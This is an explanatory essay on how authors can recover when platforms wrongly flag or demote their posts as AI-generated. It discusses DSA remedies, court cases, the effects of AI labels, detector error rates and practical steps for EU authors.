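Posts on X fade faster than any of these. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, tracked about 5,000 tweets for eleven hours and counted their views again after a day. Half of the tweets had received half of their first-day views within about 80 minutes. At that rate, the formula predicts almost no further views after a day, but real tweets fade more slowly towards the end. In another sample, 30% of tweets gained no views between the first day and the third, 36% gained up to 10%, and 5.5% gained more than 50%. So for about two in three tweets, a reversal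 after 24 hours would recover at most 9% of the views they would have had by the third day.

Facebook posts keep drawing engagement for a little longer. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts by American news publishers around the time of the Capitol riot. Within one day, 78% of ordinary posts had received at least 80% of the likes, shares and comments they would ever get, and within two days 93% had. Facebook usually took about a day to remove a post, and the study estimates that removals in normal times prevented only 21% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have had. If Facebook took a day to reverse a wrongful demotion, the author would presumably recover about a fifth of the post's normal engagement.

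*Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of illegal content and found a similar pattern. Removing a post within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, while removing it after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. The model assumes that people prefer to share recent and popular posts. If real feeds work similarly, a restored essay does worse than the table suggests, because it comes back old and with few reactions.

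None of these studies covers long essays or LinkedIn, and people may keep reading a guide to pruning apple trees for months. But a post about Thursday's council vote needs to be read in time, whatever the usual half-life of posts on the platform.

Meta has treated a late correction as pointless. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a fake video of destruction in Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views on Facebook. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that too much time had passed for a warning label to be relevant. The Board replied that Meta should have corrected its mistake as soon as it learned of it.

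### Remedies for one author

| Remedy | Has anyone ordered or offered it? | What the author has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring eligibility | Yes, Meta after a review and a Belgian court | That the demotion was wrong | It usually comes too late |
| Showing the post again | Apparently not | How many readers it lost | It takes places from other posts |
| Clearing the account's record | Yes, TikTok after a dispute ruling | That the recorded violation was wrong | It protects only later posts |
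| Correcting the label | Yes, Meta changed its wording in 2024 | What AI did to the work | Earlier readers won't see the correction |
| Suspending the penalty during review | Only by court order | An arguable case | Spammers would appeal everything |
| Compensation | Yes, Dutch and Belgian courts | A loss she can measure | It is slow and usually small |

*Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes the case that the politician Tom Vandendriessche brought against Meta. The Ghent appeal court first issued a provisional order that Meta lift the shadowban or pay €1,000 an hour. That is a strong incentive, but the order came in October 2022, about 20 months after the restriction began. In its final judgment in June 2024, the court found that Vandendriessche had not proved that the shadowban lasted beyond 2021. The provisional order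 may therefore have required Meta to lift a restriction that had already ended.

His figures show why this was hard to settle. According to heise online's *Range throttling*, his page's average reach fell from 89,345 to 4,614 between March and December 2021, then recovered to only 24,284 in 2022, 27% of its earlier level. Meta replied that many factors affect reach and that it had cut the distribution of social content across the platform in 2021, and the court found this persuasive. An author whose audience stays away after a reversal has the same difficulty. A record of the restriction's start and end dates would resolve it, and Article 17 of the DSA already requires a statement of reasons to include the duration where relevant.

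Showing the post again would come closest to undoing the harm. Broadcasters similarly rerun adverts for free when a programme attracts fewer viewers than promised. A platform that had lowered the hospital essay's score from 0.60 to 0.45 could use its logs to work out which readers would have seen it, then recommend it to them or to similar readers until it had made up the lost views. Each extra showing would displace somebody else's post, perhaps one that readers would now prefer. That objection is weak for a single essay that the platform suppressed by mistake, but stronger after a faulty detector has demoted a million posts. Showing the essay again is also useless if the vote has already taken place.

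The author can approximate this remedy by republishing the essay as a new post, which restarts its time in the feed. The platform would first have to exempt the text from the detector, or the detector might flag it again and record a second violation.

An account's record of violations matters because Meta can stop recommending the whole account after repeated violations. In a case from Romania, Appeals Centre Europe found that TikTok had wrongly suspended a user for hate speech. It recommended that TikTok restore the content and remove the "strike" from the account, and TikTok reported that it had done so. An author who wins an AI dispute should ask for both. Otherwise, a photographer's picture could return to recommendations while the false flag still counted against her account.

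Suspending a demotion during review would let a wrongly demoted author keep the readers she would otherwise lose while waiting. If review takes three days and a post gets half its remaining readers each day, she would lose 87.5% of her readers without a suspension. But a campaigner who floods a feed with 300 generated posts a day could have a program appeal every demotion, and each post would then reach 87.5% of its normal audience before the platform ruled on it.

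A limit on suspensions would deal with much of this abuse. If each account could suspend only one penalty at a time, the campaigner would protect one of the 900 posts he publishes during a three-day review, while an essayist who posts monthly would be fully protected. The campaigner could still spread his posts over hundreds of accounts, so the platform might reserve suspensions for accounts above a certain age. That would exclude some newcomers, but they would be no worse off than they are today.

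Platforms can correct some errors without a long review. At User Rights, a dispute body, the platform sees the complainant's explanation at the outset and can reverse its decision before any ruling. Eder and colleagues report that one platform settled more than half of its cases this way and another only about 2%. At CEAH, another dispute body, platforms did so in 16 of 165 concluded cases. The variation suggests that some platforms do not seriously reconsider their decisions.

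### Compensation and the problem of measuring a lost audience

Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation "in accordance with Union and national law" for losses that a platform causes by breaching its duties under the Act. National law therefore governs how a claimant proves that the breach caused the loss, and how a court calculates the compensation. Neither Mekić's $1.87 nor the Belgian award was based on Article 54.

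An author who relies on Article 54 has to identify a breach, and a detector's mistake is not automatically one. A platform that used a well-tested detector, sent a proper notice and promptly reversed its decision may have met all its duties, even if the demotion lost her most of her readers. Her claim is stronger if the platform never told her about the demotion, because she could argue that, if notified on the first day, she would have complained and recovered part of her audience. The platform would answer that the demotion itself, rather than the lack of notice, caused the loss. Courts have not yet settled how much a missed chance to appeal is worth.

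The Ghent court valued Vandendriessche's lost reach by what he spent to replace it. He had bought advertisements aimed at his own followers, who would otherwise have seen his posts for free. The court awarded him the cost of those advertisements for 2021, and heise online reports a further €500 for damage to his reputation. The court refused the later advertising costs because he could not prove that the restriction had continued.

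This method suits politicians and businesses, who keep invoices. The hospital essayist would probably have none. She could estimate the price of reaching the missing 2,460 people through advertising, but a court might reply that she never spent the money and would not have earned any from the essay. A freelance journalist is better placed if an editor confirms in writing that he withdrew a commission because her audience had collapsed.

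Contract law may help people who pay for reach. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta point out that a paid X subscription promises more visibility, so a shadowbanned subscriber arguably isn't getting what they paid for. They suggest testing the EU's Digital Content Directive, which makes sellers of digital services liable when the service does not match the contract. But they say it is unclear what the directive offers a customer beyond ending the subscription, which would not restore the account's reach.

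### What a wrong AI label costs without any penalty

Readers tend to think less of work when they believe AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made.

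The closest evidence on the effects of false labels comes from research on headlines cited by Wu and colleagues. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when a person had written them. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which AI labels reduced engagement with TikTok posts.

Other results are weaker. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports that, in the British survey experiment described earlier, a label reduced people's interest in a policy described in the text but had no significant effect on their support for it. *Know Your Author* (2026) cautions that much of the research compares works by people with different works by models, and so cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the work's quality. The painting and headline studies are more convincing because they varied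 the label rather than the work.

A modest loss of interest can greatly reduce an essay's reach. If a label made readers a fifth less likely to open the hospital essay and the ranking software learned this, the essay's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.48, below the 0.50 it needed for a place in the feed. Under Leerssen's test, the platform would not owe the essay's author a notice.

A creator may lose more when the platform flags her work than when she labels it herself. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models viewers as valuing labelled work at a fraction f of its quality. If the platform flags AI use that the creator didn't disclose, viewers multiply that value by a second fraction, k, because they suspect her of hiding it. If f is 0.8 and k is 0.9, a picture worth 100 falls to 80 if she labels it herself and to 72 if the platform does. A photographer who used no AI would therefore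 lose less by falsely labelling her picture in advance than by waiting for a false flag, even before counting Meta's recommendation penalty.

The harm a label does also depends on who reads it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that people who know AI well tend to see its use as practical, while others may take it as a sign of laziness or incompetence. A more informative label might reduce the harm. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment with AI-generated news images in which people responded better to an explanation that the image protected someone's privacy than to a bare disclaimer. For the nurse who wrote in Polish, "translated with AI" would be more accurate than "AI-generated" and probably less damaging.

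### Informing readers instead of ranking

Platforms could prevent wrongful demotion by showing provenance signals to readers and no longer using them to rank posts. The Oversight Board took roughly this position on the Haifa video. It considered a "High Risk AI" label proportionate because a label restricts speech much less than removal, and noted that the label would not itself demote the post. The Board also wants Meta to show users Content Credentials wherever they exist, so that readers can see a file's history. A photographer could then point to her picture's editing record in public instead of arguing with a reviewer.

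Some Board members thought a label alone was too weak during a war, and wanted Meta to also demote such content or stop recommending it. *Drowning in AI Slop* gives them some support, citing studies in which labels did not cancel the harm of misleading AI content and made people more likely to believe misleading content that had no label. It also reports that users generally like AI labels and would prefer to see them on all AI content. Labels help even less with spam, because a reader who has to scroll past 300 labelled posts still loses the time.

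These objections justify demoting deceptive or mass-produced posts, but not demoting a post for its origin alone. In Wu and colleagues' data on almost a million LinkedIn posts, an author's posts received about 1.5% more engagement for each 0.1 rise in an AI score that runs from 0 to 1. Most of the difference came from other features, mainly length and the absence of links. With those held constant, the AI score predicted almost no difference in overall engagement.

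LinkedIn members could respond to AI-assisted posts much as they did to others when nobody told them about the AI. The data end in February 2026, before LinkedIn announced its measures against generic posts. Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since posts that beg for comments get more of them. But a platform that wants to demote begging can detect it directly, and begging is easier to prove than AI authorship and easier for an author to correct.

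### Asking for more evidence before a penalty

A platform that ranks by AI origin could require a second, different kind of evidence. The hypothetical detector catches 94% of AI posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones. Suppose a check on account behaviour, such as posting faster than a person could write, catches half of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones, and the two err independently.

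| AI-made posts per 1,000 | Evidence required | AI posts demoted | Human posts demoted | Share of demotions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Detector score | 47 | 57 | 55% |
| 50 | Score and behaviour | 23 or 24 | 1 | 5% |
| 400 | Detector score | 376 | 36 | 9% |
| 400 | Score and behaviour | 188 | 1 | 0.4% |

Half of the AI posts the detector caught now escape demotion. Most of these would come from accounts that post at a human pace, where each post does less harm to the feed, so the tradeoff seems worthwhile. A second detector that also relies on style would help less, because a formal essay by a second-language writer could mislead both.

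Higher thresholds for short or edited texts sound simpler, but the same change has opposite effects on the two. In the green-list watermark example, a 64-token reply that a model wrote alone and a 1,600-token essay in which it wrote a fifth both scored z = 4.8. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 would clear both. A better rule would estimate the model's share of the text. With 80% of the model's tokens green, that share is approximately

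s = z / (0.6√T)

which gives 100% for the reply and 20% for the essay. A platform could then set its penalty to begin at, say, 70%. The estimate is rough for short texts, with an error of about 20 percentage points either way at 64 tokens. It also goes wrong in factual passages, where the model has less choice of words. If only 65% of its tokens were green, a wholly generated essay would look half human. AI companies would have to supply estimates suited to each kind of text, and the Code of Practice leaves even the reporting of proportions optional.

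In Karr and colleagues' test of style-based detectors, raising the threshold moderately spared few polished abstracts, so a minimum text length is the more reliable safeguard. However, spammers would get around it by writing short posts.

Treating AI-assisted work differently from AI-generated work would protect the essayist and the nurse. Snapchat and Meta already make a similar distinction for visual work. For text, the objection is that nobody can reliably tell the two apart from the finished post, and a spammer would claim that AI had only assisted him. A platform could accept that claim unless other evidence contradicted it, such as the account publishing 300 posts a day, though a false claim would still protect a single post.

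### Checking the detector in public

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta invest in better tools for detecting AI images, audio and video, and share data on their performance by language and country. The same duty should apply to text, where the gaps between languages are probably larger. Platforms that existed before ChatGPT already have human writing in every language in their archives, so they wouldn't have to pay to collect it. If a detector flags none of 300 old human posts, its false positive rate on such posts is probably below 1%. Testing 300 posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 7,200 posts, which is very few for a company that scans millions a day.

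The better objection is that old posts differ from new ones, because people now polish their writing with AI and some have picked up its phrases. A detector company may also have trained its product on the same archive. Publishing the rates would still expose the worst failures, such as a detector that works in English but flags a quarter of Estonian posts.

Checking random samples of flagged posts by hand would measure how many flags on current writing are wrong. If 80 posts in a sample of 1,000 turned out to be wrongly flagged, the platform could say that between about 6% and 10% of its demotions were mistakes. But reviewers cannot recognise AI writing well enough to judge the sample by reading it, so they would have to ask authors for drafts and explanations, and many would not reply. A platform could pay authors a small sum and report how many did not answer. At an hour per case, a sample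 of 1,000 would take 1,000 hours, which is a small expense for Meta or LinkedIn but not for a small essay site. A small site could check fewer posts, or not demote on detector scores at all.

The Board also asked Meta to publish the criteria for penalties on undisclosed AI content, the account features they limit, and how long they last. At the time, Meta's policy stated only that failing to disclose "may result in penalties". The December rule meets only part of this request, since coverage of it doesn't give the length of an account-wide penalty.

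### Enforcement that does not depend on one author

Most authors lose too little from one demotion to justify a lawsuit, so several proposals aim to change the system. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta favour complaints to regulators. Eder, Russo and their co-authors from Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, want platforms and dispute bodies to exchange case data through standard technical connections, and all dispute bodies to report in the same way on whether platforms carried out their rulings. Tremau would profit from such connections, but the problem is real, since Appeals Centre Europe still does not receive consistent data on what happens after its rulings. The Centre reports that platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards.

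Civil society groups can also go to court themselves. After the Amsterdam district court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025, Meta changed its feed settings for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Three months is too slow to save a demoted post, but the change helped every Dutch user.

German consumer groups have a similar option. In *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), the higher regional court in Bamberg held that supervision by public authorities does not prevent a consumer association from suing to stop breaches of the DSA. That case concerned feed settings and reporting forms. A suit over missing demotion notices would be a natural next step. An association could bring together hundreds of authors whose cases look weak individually, but an order to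 stop the practice would not compensate any of them.

### What an author can do now

For an author in the EU, speed matters most at the beginning and evidence later on:

1. On the first day, she should save the exact published text, her drafts and any conversation with an AI model. She should also record her view counts, separating followers from other readers if the platform shows this.
2. She should look for a notice in her email, her account status page and the post's statistics. If she finds none, she can write to the platform's contact point, ask whether it has restricted the post and request a statement of reasons. She can send a GDPR request for any AI label or score on the same day, since the platform normally has a month to answer.
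3. If the subject is urgent, she should publish the essay somewhere else or email it to her readers without waiting for an answer. Reposting on the same platform risks a second flag.
4. If she finds a restriction, she should use the platform's complaint system at once. She should ask it to lift the demotion, clear her account's record, correct any label and show the post again. The platform will probably ignore the last request, but it costs nothing to ask.
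5. If the platform refuses or does not reply, she can go to a certified dispute body that covers it. Eligibility may depend on when the restriction began, so she should not wait for months.
6. If the platform sent no proper notice or nobody considered her complaint, she can report this to her national regulator. She should do so before suing, because a pending court case can weigh against a request for enforcement.
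7. She should consider court only if she has invoices, lost fees or another loss she can document, or if the demotion covers her whole account and is still in force.

An author outside the EU can still take the steps that depend on her own records and use whatever review the platform offers. She cannot demand an Article 17 notice or take her case to the EU's dispute bodies. In Britain she can complain about an automated demotion but has no matching right to be told about it, and in the United States she depends largely on the platform's promises. The columnist in Brazil has the European watermark in her text but no right under EU law to an explanation.
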